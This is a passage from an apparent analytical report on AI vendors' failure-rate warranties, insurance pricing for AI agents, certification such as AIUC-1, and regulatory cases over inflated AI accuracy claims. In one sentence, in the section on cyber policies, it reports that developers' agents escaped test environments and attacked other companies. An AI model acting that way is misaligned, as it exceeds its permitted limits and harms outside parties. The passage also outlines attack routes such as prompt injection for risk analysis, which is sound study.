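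The count of zero payouts doesn't show that breaches were rare. By the rule of three, no payouts in 1,000 customer-years would put an upper bound of about 0.3% a year on the rate of *paid claims*. The rate of breaches could be much higher if the vendor or its insurer refused most claims, or if customers read the terms and didn't file. eSentire, another security company, advises buyers to ask whether any customer has claimed successfully. Buyers should also ask how many customers had the warranty and how many claims the vendor refused. If they don't know the number of refusals, a high number of payouts could mean generous terms or a bad product.

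It helps if someone other than the vendor decides warranty claims. Arctic Wolf has an outside company, Cysurance, decide all claims under its warranty and make the payments, but an outside company can still only apply the terms it is given.

### Warranties that disappeared

Coalition counted six warranties from before 2020 and found that four, including WhiteHat's, seemed to have disappeared. Another company acquired WhiteHat. Cymmetria, which had offered $1 million, shut down after a private equity firm bought it. KnowBe4 also retired its ransom guarantee, which had been worth about $1,000. By early 2021, the average ransom was $154,108.

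Six is a small sample, and other vendors have done the opposite. Arctic Wolf raised its limit from $1 million in 2021 to $3 million in May 2025. Business of Tech (2025) took the increase as a sign that the vendor was sharing its customers' risk, but also called warranties "positioning tools" and expected many exclusions.

A warranty's disappearance matters because breaches are rare for any one customer. At a claim rate of 6.6% a year, a large business has only about a 29% chance of making an insurance claim within five years. If the vendor drops the warranty after that, most customers will never have found out whether it would pay. The AI vendor's promise can be tested sooner, because the agent handles so many conversations that the buyer will know within months roughly how often it fails, provided that someone counts the failures.

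### The failure rate behind the promise

All these vendors promise money after an incident, but none of the terms described here states how often incidents will happen. At least one vendor, SentinelOne, had an estimate. Grossman told Dark Reading that the company's tests put a protected device's chance of being infected with ransomware over a year at 1%. *Get Hacked and Your Cybersecurity Company May Pay* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) reports that the company's data on missed attacks helped persuade an insurer to back the warranty.

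With a 1% infection rate and a limit of $1,000 per machine, the warranty would cost at most about $10 per machine a year. A customer with 1,000 machines would have ten infections in an average year and could claim $10,000. It could claim the advertised $1 million only if all 1,000 machines were infected. The insurer would worry about that case, which is possible because ransomware spreads.

SentinelOne could therefore have promised a failure rate, but money was more useful to customers than a percentage, and a published rate of 1% would have looked bad beside competitors who published nothing. An AI vendor that states a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is publishing the kind of figure that security companies have avoided. The buyer can check that figure, which is not possible with a promise of "up to $1 million".

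Stating a rate also avoids some arguments about cause. Woods notes that investigators often can't find a single cause for a breach, because attackers move through several systems and the legal system gives companies reasons to obscure what went wrong. Security vendors deal with this by listing the incidents they cover. Even so, two vendors might both have to pay for one incident, or each might blame the other's product.

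AI agents have the same problem. If an agent gives out an address, the fault could lie with the underlying model, the vendor's instructions or the buyer's database. The model clause avoids most of this problem by counting any failure within the operating conditions, whoever caused it. A vendor that paid only for failures "caused by the agent" would invite an investigation of every disputed conversation.

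Woods and Moore concluded that warranties transferred too little risk to fix the market but had one underrated benefit, which was to stop vendors from exaggerating. A company that advertises complete protection but excludes stolen passwords from its warranty shows customers where the protection ends. The buyer of an AI agent can learn the same thing by asking for cover and seeing what the vendor excludes. A vendor that will cover variants of its 50 tested scenarios, but not attacks invented after the contract starts, shows how far it trusts its own 5,000 tests.

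## Pricing the promise and insuring it

A vendor that promises to pay for excess failures has to add the expected payments to its price or find an insurer to make them. The model clause set the payment at $100 for each failure above 1,000. Suppose the buyer still expects one million conversations a year but negotiates $200 instead.

### Doubt about the failure rate

If everyone knew that the agent's true failure rate was 0.06%, the warranty would cost almost nothing. The agent would fail about 600 times a year, and chance would almost never push the total past the limit of 1,000. Even if the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the warranty would cost only about $2,500 a year on average, because the agent would stay within the limit in about half the years and exceed it by a few dozen failures in the rest.

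Nobody knows the true failure rate, and the vendor's 5,000 tests support an upper bound of 0.06% only if they were all independent. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 5% chance that the rate is really 0.3%. At that rate, the agent would fail 3,000 times and the warranty would pay $400,000. This possibility adds $20,000 a year to the warranty's expected cost and accounts for nearly all of it.

The insurer can't derive that 5% from the vendor's 95% confidence level. It has to judge how similar the test variants were, how good the grader was and how often agents like this one turn out worse than their tests suggested. Evidence that lowered the 5% to 1% would cut the expected cost to $4,000, so it would be worth up to $16,000 a year.

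### When every agent fails at once

If the insurer covers 100 such contracts, its expected payout is $2 million a year whether the agents fail separately or together, but its losses in the worst years are very different. If each agent has an independent 5% chance of being bad, about five will be, and the insurer will owe more than $4 million in only about 1% of years. If all 100 agents run on one model and the 5% chance is that the model itself is bad, the insurer will pay almost nothing in 95% of years and $40 million in the other 5%.

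The insurer must have that money available, and the investors who supply it want a return. The table uses an assumed return of 10% a year on everything beyond the expected payout, and it leaves out the insurer's own costs and profit.

| How the 100 agents fail | Money needed to pay in at least 98% of years | Price per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Each separately | $4 million | $22,000 |
| In four groups of 25, each on a different model | $10 million | $28,000 |
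| All together | $40 million | $58,000 |

The average agent is equally risky in every row, but the price in the last row is nearly three times the expected cost. So a vendor with an excellent agent could get an expensive quote because the developer of its model has many other customers.

Spreading the contracts over several models would help less than the table suggests. Three developers account for most deployments, and some attacks work on several developers' models, so the groups of contracts would not fail independently.

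In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They considered this dependence on a few models the clearest new problem for insurers. None of the products covered losses that build up across many policyholders at once. Insurers pass on some hurricane risk through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a storm meets stated conditions. Leung and colleagues point out that AI has no accepted event to use in place of the storm, since an outage or the withdrawal of a model may not match customers' losses.

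Governments have stepped in for other shared risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, partly modelled on the one for nuclear power. According to the report, the comparison is imperfect because the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. Leung and colleagues expect a backstop to come last, if at all, because no large shared AI loss has yet forced the government to act.

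### Insurance against missed targets

The reinsurer Munich Re has sold insurance for AI performance since 2018, under a product now called aiSure. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* and its paper on generative AI describe roughly four steps:

1. Munich Re reviews how the company built the model and how it updates and monitors it, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data.
2. It uses past performance data to estimate how likely the model is to fall short in future. The model's quality and stability determine the premium.
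3. The parties agree on a threshold, for example that a fraud-detection model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions.
4. If the model misses the threshold, Munich Re pays for the resulting losses. Nobody has to prove that the vendor was legally liable.

One version of aiSure backs a vendor's guarantee to its customers, which is what the vendor in the running example needs. Another covers a company's losses from AI it uses itself, and a third covers lawsuits, such as claims that a model discriminated against job applicants.

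In February 2026 the insurer Mosaic began selling similar cover with Munich Re's technical help, for up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, gave examples of thresholds in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A developer might promise that a property valuation model will come within 10% of the sale price, or that a quality-control system will detect 95% of defects. Mosaic also requires historical data comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes.

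In these examples, the right answer usually becomes known with little effort, when the house sells or a customer returns the defective part. But a leaked address may never be discovered, so the vendor would have to create its own record by reviewing a random sample of past conversations.

Mosaic's policy is also a poor fit for the vendor's promise because it leaves data breaches to other policies. Bertram said that it "isn't about system uptime or cyber incidents", so a leaked address would probably fall outside it. An improper refund might count as an inaccurate decision if the policy defined accuracy that way.

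The distinction between attacks and poor performance is not sharp. Fraudsters change their methods to avoid detection, so an insurer that guarantees a fraud-detection model is already taking on risk from people who adapt. That risk is manageable because fraud is common enough to leave a long record of how the model has performed.

Armilla's warranty, backed by the insurer Chaucer and the reinsurer Greenlight Re, pays when an AI system misses a threshold in the vendor's contract. Armilla gives the example of a bank's AI assistant and cites resistance to jailbreaking. This example is the closest public precedent for insuring the vendor's promise, but Armilla doesn't say how the assistant was tested or how much the warranty would pay.

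### Pricing attacks and model changes

Munich Re suggests pricing insurance against privacy attacks from the success rate of simulated attacks, but the insurer must still guess how many real attacks will occur. The vendor's price depends largely on that guess. Suppose the insurer assumes that 1.2% of attacks succeed, the upper bound after allowing for similar variants. If there are 50,000 attacks in a year, the agent fails about 600 times and the insurer pays nothing. If there are 200,000, it fails 2,400 times and the insurer pays $280,000. The insurer might therefore ask the buyer to limit how many conversations each account can have.

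If the underlying model gets worse, Munich Re could change the fee as well as pause the guarantee or adjust its threshold.

The insurer's right to pause the guarantee could remove most of what the vendor is paying for. If the model gets worse in January and the agent starts failing in 0.3% of conversations, it has about 250 failures a month and doesn't pass 1,000 until the end of April. An insurer that noticed and paused the guarantee before then might owe nothing for its share of the $40 million year, and vendors would have to pay their customers themselves.

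A right to reprice has a similar effect. If the chance of a 0.3% failure rate rose from 5% to 50%, the expected cost would rise from $20,000 to $200,000. A vendor that had sold its agent at a fixed annual price couldn't pass that increase on to its customers.

The vendor should therefore make sure that its insurance keeps covering any part of the warranty that is still in force. The model clause suspends only the promised rate after a model change, so a policy that suspended all cover would leave the vendor uninsured for major failures when they may be most likely.

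### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) links insurance to a certificate for AI agents. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements, such as preventing one customer's data from reaching another and restricting unsafe use of tools. These requirements include 130 controls, half of them mandatory, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the voice-AI company ElevenLabs.

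A company that wants the certificate first fixes any gaps in its safeguards and policies. AIUC then runs thousands of simulations against the working product, including prompt injections and attempts to trigger unauthorised actions. An outside auditor checks the company's controls, a service BSI advertises in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate, which lasts a year. It repeats the technical tests every quarter. Limebear estimates that getting certified takes four to eight weeks.

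ElevenLabs was the first company to put an AIUC-1-backed policy into effect for voice agents. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. ElevenLabs doesn't say how many they failed. Even if they failed none and the tests were independent, 417 tests would give an upper bound of about 0.7% on a category's failure rate, seven times the 1 in 1,000 the vendor is promising. Supporting that promise in every category would take nearly 42,000 tests.

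The standard doesn't require any particular failure rate. Its July 2026 requirements, which appear in AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, include tests of tool use at least every three months but no limit on the share an agent may fail. The controls for adversarial testing call for companies to record the results and set repair deadlines by severity, also without a pass mark.

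AIUC's submission gives a hypothetical example, close to the vendor's case, of an agent that might make an unauthorised refund. A tester tries to make it do so, and the report records the acceptance criteria, the findings, any repairs and the remaining risk. The institution using the agent then decides whether to accept that risk. An AIUC-1 certificate therefore doesn't show that an agent's failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, though the tests behind it might help to estimate that rate. Limebear says the tests produce pass and fail rates for each category, so a buyer could ask for those rates, the number of tests and how many distinct scenarios the tests came from.

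Critics object that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money, so it has a reason to be strict.

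That reply would be stronger if AIUC carried all the risk. Leung and colleagues describe AIUC and Armilla as managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies for insurers, which normally pay most claims. AIUC would still suffer if its certified agents caused heavy losses, because insurers could stop backing it, but rating agencies also had reputations to lose. The arrangement is probably better than certification by a firm with no stake in claims, but a buyer could reasonably ask how much of each loss AIUC bears.

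AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If 100 vendors pass the same simulations, a weakness the simulations miss could affect all of them, even if they use different models.

### Which policies cover attacks

| Product | What triggers payment | Advertised limit | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure | A missed performance target | Varies by customer | Insurable in principle if simulations can estimate how often losses occur |
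| Mosaic with aiSure | A missed accuracy target | 15 million | Data breaches left to other policies |
| Armilla warranty | A missed contractual threshold | None published | One example cites jailbreaking and data disclosure |
| AIUC-1-backed policy | Losses from an agent's errors | $50 million | AIUC's public materials include data leakage |

These descriptions come from public materials, and the policies themselves may cover less. Leung and colleagues give the same warning about their own comparison, in which AIUC appeared to cover 44 of the 55 threats, Armilla's liability policy 30 and aiSure 12. A longer list may only reflect broader marketing. aiSure's list is shorter, but its trigger is more precise, which may make claims easier.

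No product expressly covered the risk from an agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out. Attackers can use that text to extract the data. The vendor's agent does all three whenever it talks to a customer. Leung and colleagues argue that one of the three abilities should be removed, and that insurers should look at an agent's design before they offer cover. The account check removes the agent's ability to read other customers' records, so an insurer could sensibly make it a condition of the policy.

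### Exclusions and reworded policies

A few specialist insurers are adding AI cover, but many larger insurers are preparing to remove it. Since 1 January 2026, any American insurer that uses the industry's common forms has been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to its general liability policies. W. R. Berkley proposed a broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which might apply even if the claimant wrongly blamed AI. CSIS cites reporting that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions by April.

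An insurer that gets approval for an exclusion might not use it. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it.

CSIS argues that an activity without insurance is effectively prohibited for many businesses. This seems too strong for AI so far, since companies have adopted agents quickly while insurers' exposure came mostly from older policies whose prices didn't account for agents. It may be true for a small vendor whose customers refuse to sign without proof of insurance.

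The exclusions in general liability policies also matter less to this vendor than they might seem to, because those policies mainly cover injuries and property damage. Liability insurers commonly refuse to cover payments that a company owes only because it promised them in a contract, so the vendor would need special cover for its $200 payments even without the exclusions. Its cyber policy matters more than its general liability policy if an address leaks.

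Insurers began reviewing their cyber policies after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most insurers were clarifying how their existing wording applied to AI, rather than adding exclusions. QBE said an ordinary cyber incident would still be covered if AI caused it.

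Coverage is uncertain when an agent uses access that its owner deliberately gave it. Many cyber policies are written for break-ins, so, like security vendors' breach warranties, they may not pay when a customer persuades the agent to reveal an address. Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for losses that one model causes at many companies, and for costly decisions that agents make while working as designed. The vendor should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers disclosures an agent makes through its normal login.

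### How little loss data there is

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but Leung and colleagues found no published claims history for any of the specialist AI products. AIUC and Armilla had sold liability cover for less than two policy years. Munich Re has a longer record with aiSure but doesn't publish its losses.

Public incidents are a poor guide to how common each kind of AI failure is. A companion study to Leung and colleagues' paper examined 3,054 AI incidents and found none caused by model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. The most common recent type was deepfake fraud. Seven insurance products covered drift, while only three covered deepfake fraud. Drift may be more common than the incident count suggests, because a gradual decline rarely makes the news.

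Losses also vary enormously in size. CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A failure-rate warranty avoids much of this variation because the contract fixes the payment at $200 and caps the annual total. The insurer mainly has to estimate how often the agent will fail and how many agents will fail together. Insuring the vendor against lawsuits from the people whose data leaked would be much harder.

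### Would insurers make agents safer?

Optimists argue that insurers will charge careless vendors more and require better safeguards, because insurers lose money when agents fail. Insurers have done this before. CSIS describes how fire insurers founded the association that writes American fire codes, and how car insurers paid for an institute whose crash tests have shaped car design. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that compulsory liability insurance would work better than letting developers choose their own safety auditors, because insurers would have their own capital at risk.

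Cyber insurance is the best evidence against the idea that insurers improve their customers' security. In a 2025 study, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers had largely failed to do so. The insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required few security measures and enforced them inconsistently. By paying customers' ransoms, they may also have helped to finance more attacks. CSIS accepts this account and argues that insurers failed because they couldn't observe their customers' security and never pooled their data.

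Insurers that test AI agents directly have a better chance of improving vendors' safeguards than cyber insurers did, because the questionnaires that cyber insurers relied on reveal much less. If better safeguards reduced the chance of a 0.3% failure rate from 5% to 1%, the insurer in the running example would also save an expected $1.6 million a year across its 100 contracts. But competition could still prevent these improvements, because an insurer that pays for thorough tests has to recover the cost, and a rival that relies on a short questionnaire can charge the vendor less. Car insurers avoided that problem by jointly funding a crash-test institute.

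Insurers would also focus on preventing the losses they pay for. The insurer in the example pays nothing for the first 1,000 failures each year, so it has little reason to help the vendor reduce failures from 900 to 100, even though 800 fewer people might be harmed. It also has little reason to prevent losses above the cap. Compulsory liability insurance would give insurers a reason to prevent harm to outsiders, but only up to the policy limit. OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.

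CSIS and two critics of cyber insurance, Schwarcz and Wolff, want government to organise the collection of AI incident data. Schwarcz and Wolff would make standardised collection compulsory, while CSIS proposes a national database modelled on aviation's system for reporting safety problems. To price a failure-rate warranty, insurers would also need companies to report how many conversations their agents handled, because a count of incidents alone doesn't give a rate.

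## Stating the rate to the public and to regulators

The vendor states its 1 in 1,000 failure rate on a public sales page, so regulators as well as customers can challenge it. If the number is false, or the vendor lacks good evidence for it, a consumer protection agency can act before any buyer sues or any failure happens. Texas has already acted against an AI company that advertised a failure rate.

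### The Pieces Technologies case

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. In August 2023, it announced that the software had written more than a million summaries, for over 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023). A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The company added that it "contractually guarantees" its low hallucination rate through a programme called SafeRead. It had therefore sold a failure-rate warranty, apparently at the hypothetical vendor's rate of 1 in 1,000. It didn't state in the announcement what a hospital would receive if the rate was higher.

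Pieces later advertised a rate of "severe" hallucinations below 1 in 100,000 and a rate of "critical" ones below 0.001%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Those two limits are equal, and both are 100 times lower than the 2023 figure. The 2023 announcement wrote its rate as "<.001", without a percent sign, so the old and new claims look almost identical. The rate may have fallen that far. The chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said in 2023 that it was improving rapidly and was on track to fall below 1 in a million.

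The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated, and his office announced a settlement in September 2024. *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024) states that at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces their patients' data in real time. It alleges that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals. The announcement doesn't give a rate that the investigators thought correct or explain how they tested the claim.

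Pieces paid no fine, although Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that the state's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The company admitted no wrongdoing but gave an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written undertaking that needs a district court's approval under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Voluntary Compliance*.

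If Pieces advertises a metric again, the assurance requires it to disclose "the meaning or definition" of the metric and the method used to calculate it, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* explains that Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used, what the product is for, its known limitations and which misuses make errors more likely.

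These duties last for five years, but lawyers disagree about whether the state's right to check on the company lasts longer. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, describes periodic monitoring through 2029, while Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG’s Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) describes an indefinite duty to answer the state's demands for proof of compliance.

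Pieces disputed the official account almost immediately. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reproduces a statement in which the company said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. It also objected that the agreement never mentions the safety of its products and deals only with how it reported hallucinations under its own system for classifying them by severity. The company said that no industry-wide system existed and that it had spent several years building one.

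The company has a point, since a settlement without an admission or a trial doesn't establish that the rate was false. But a private severity scale is a good reason for the disclosure duties, because a hospital that read "<1 per 100,000" couldn't tell whether a wrong drug dose counted as severe, or who had decided. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in September 2025 (SmarterDx, 2025).

### How much evidence 1 in 100,000 needs

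By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed to review about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support its claim at 95% confidence. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* reports a study in which a well-trained clinician needed an average of 92 minutes to label one AI-generated summary. At that pace, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 people working full time for a year. Supporting the older claim of 0.1% would have required about 3,000 summaries and 4,600 hours, which a company of this size could probably manage.

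A reviewer who looked only for severe errors would be faster. Software could also pick out suspicious summaries first, but the result would then depend on how many errors the software missed. Complaints from hospital staff are weaker evidence, because a doctor who reads the summary instead of the whole record is unlikely to notice that part of the summary is invented.

Pieces Technologies (2024) reported more than 5.4 million summaries by 10 September 2024. The advertised rate of 1 in 100,000 would allow 54 severe errors among them, and the 2023 rate would allow 5,400. Patients would probably care more about a rate per patient. In 2023 patients had about 14 summaries each on average, so errors at the advertised rate could affect about 1 patient in 7,200.

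### Substantiation under US law

The main federal law on advertising claims is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Since a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken the view that an objective claim about a product implies that the seller had a reasonable basis for it. The seller must have that basis when it makes the claim. A vendor that invents a failure rate therefore breaks the law even if the rate later turns out to be right.

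The evidence a claim needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of better evidence and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. An advertisement that cites a test needs at least that test to support it. The hypothetical vendor did run its 5,000 simulated attacks, so "none of 5,000 simulated attacks succeeded" is true. "At most 1 in 1,000 conversations" is much harder to defend, because an expert would see that the 5,000 attacks came from only 50 scenarios and that nobody had measured how often customers attack.

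In three recent cases, the FTC challenged claims about how well an AI product works.

**Workado** sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed that it was over 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was reliable only on academic writing, whereas customers were submitting marketing copy. Its accuracy on non-academic AI-generated text was around 53%, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025). An FTC official compared the product to a coin toss. This is another case of the operational-profile problem, since good performance on one kind of input was no evidence of good performance on the inputs that customers used.

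The FTC voted 3 to 0 to approve a final order that allows Workado to advertise the accuracy of its detectors only if it has competent and reliable evidence. The proposed order had required the evidence to be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", and the company to post a description of it online within a day of making a claim. Timeliness is the hard requirement for an AI vendor, because a test of an older model is weak evidence for a claim about the current one.

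**IntelliVision** is closer to the vendor's situation because it made a claim about attacks, telling customers that a photograph or video could not fool its facial recognition software. The FTC alleged that it lacked adequate support for this claim and voted 5 to 0 to prohibit it from making claims about detecting such fakes without competent and reliable testing.

In the same case, IntelliVision had also said that it trained its software on millions of faces. According to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, the FTC alleged that the company had images of only about 100,000 people and had used technology to create variants of them. A vendor that advertises 5,000 attacks without mentioning the 50 scenarios is doing something similar.

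Evolv makes AI-powered scanners that schools and stadiums use to look for weapons. According to Holyoak (2024), *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, the company allegedly claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and outperform metal detectors. According to the FTC's complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student, and when the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to 50%. The maker of an AI agent that handles refunds faces the same trade-off if it advertises low rates of both improper refunds and wrongly refused ones.

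According to the FTC, the settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about weapons detection and let certain schools cancel multiyear contracts. Evolv paid no fine and admitted no guilt. Cera and Koppelman, in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, found that some schools were keeping the scanners and one customer hoped to buy more. The right to cancel is still a useful remedy for a buyer who relied on a false rate, and the settlement shows that the FTC will protect institutions as well as households.

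These cases don't tell a vendor how many tests it needs. The companies settled, so no court ruled on confidence levels or independence, and Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) describes the standard for AI performance claims as still unsettled. The orders mostly expose companies to penalties for future conduct. A company that violates a final FTC order can owe more than $50,000 per violation, so a second unsupported claim could cost far more than the first.

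### What has changed at the FTC

Federal policy on AI has become friendlier to developers since these cases began. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government asked the FTC to reconsider orders that "unduly burden AI innovation" (BCLP, *Ctrl Alt Deceive*). That December the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, a writing tool that people could use to generate fake reviews. But that order concerned what users might do with the product, not a claim about how well it worked.

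In July 2026 the FTC proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It targets developers who secretly steer their models' answers toward ideological or other undisclosed aims. Errors caused by the technology's limits generally don't raise the same concerns, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The comment period closed on 31 July, and the FTC appears not to have issued a final version.

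This tolerance for hallucinations does not cover a vendor's published failure rate, because the proposal concerns a model's output to its users. A rate on a sales page is the vendor's own statement about the model, and the vendor can check it before publishing. Support for the older rule also crosses party lines. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, wrote a *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) in the Evolv case, and the commission finalised the Workado order during his chairmanship.

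### Government buyers and investors

False statements about security can cost much more when the customer is the US government. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

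The defence contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025 over an inaccurate security score. Contractors score themselves from −203 to 110 on how fully they have implemented a set of required controls. MORSECORP reported 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired calculated −142, but the company did not correct its reported score until June 2023, after it had received a subpoena. The original score might have been an honest mistake, but leaving it uncorrected for 11 months after the consultant's report was much harder to excuse.

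Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, paid $9.8 million the same year to settle allegations that it sold federal agencies products with security weaknesses. The Justice Department maintained that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. The hypothetical vendor would run the same risk if it sold its agent to a federal agency. Suppose its statistician warned that the 5,000 tests were equivalent to only about 240 independent ones, and managers still repeated the 1 in 1,000 rate in their bid. The agency could have a claim even if no address had leaked, and the statistician would be well placed to blow the whistle.

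Investors have had less success. In an attack discovered in 2020, Russian hackers used software updates from SolarWinds to enter the networks of companies and government agencies. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown. It alleged that a statement on the company's website had misled investors about password and access controls that staff knew were poor.

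In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims about the website statement continue. He treated general boasts about security in press releases and blog posts as puffery, too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The descriptions of controls, however, were specific enough to compare with what the company did, and a stated failure rate would be even more specific.

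The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 without any payment, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. SolarWinds had already paid $26 million to settle with its shareholders. A listed AI vendor therefore still has reason to worry about private lawsuits, even if the SEC is less willing to bring such cases.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide who gets credit, to disclose performance figures. Under Article 15, these systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with any foreseeable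 circumstances that could affect it.

The Act sets no maximum failure rate. Levy and Perl see this as its central gap, since the law requires developers to show that a system's risk is acceptable without defining acceptable risk in numbers. Article 9 requires testing against "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, but it lets the provider choose them. One company could set its limit at 1 error in 10,000 and a competitor at 1 in 50, and both could comply if those limits suited the products' purposes.

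The duty to resist attacks is even less numerical. High-risk systems must be resilient against outsiders who try to change their behaviour, such as by poisoning the training data or crafting inputs that cause mistakes. The provider's measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the Act doesn't specify how many attempts a system must withstand or how skilled the attacker should be. A provider could declare an attack success rate of 1% after a weak test while a more careful competitor declares 20% after a strong one, and a buyer comparing the two figures might choose the less secure product.

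These rules are also not yet in force. High-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but amendments in 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had fallen well behind on the technical standards, originally due in 2025. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The new standards may still not include a number, since Levy and Perl describe existing AI standards as almost exclusively about process.

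The vendor's customer-service agent would probably not be high-risk, so the vendor's main duty would be to make sure that customers know they are talking to a machine. If a bank used the agent to decide on loans, for example, the agent would be high-risk and the vendor would have to declare its accuracy. A provider that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

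### IDx-DR and the error rates that medical regulators accept

Medical regulators have long accepted products with known error rates. IDx-DR is an AI system that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as the first device to make such a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

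In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where ordinary staff photographed their eyes. A specialist centre in Wisconsin independently graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and its grades served as the correct answers. The developers could not change the software during the trial. Results from 819 people were complete enough to analyse.

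The researchers had set targets in advance for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system correctly clears.

| Measure | Target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Both results beat their targets, but the interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so the trial doesn't show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is above 85%. The interval is wide because only 198 of the 819 people had the disease. The researchers published the interval, which gave doctors the bound as well as the measured rate. That is more than Pieces or Workado gave their customers.

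The system missed about 1 in 8 people with the disease. That failure rate would be far too high for a customer-service agent leaking addresses, but it was acceptable for screening because the alternative was often no examination. According to the FDA, about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. A specialist can also correct the mistake when the system refers someone wrongly.

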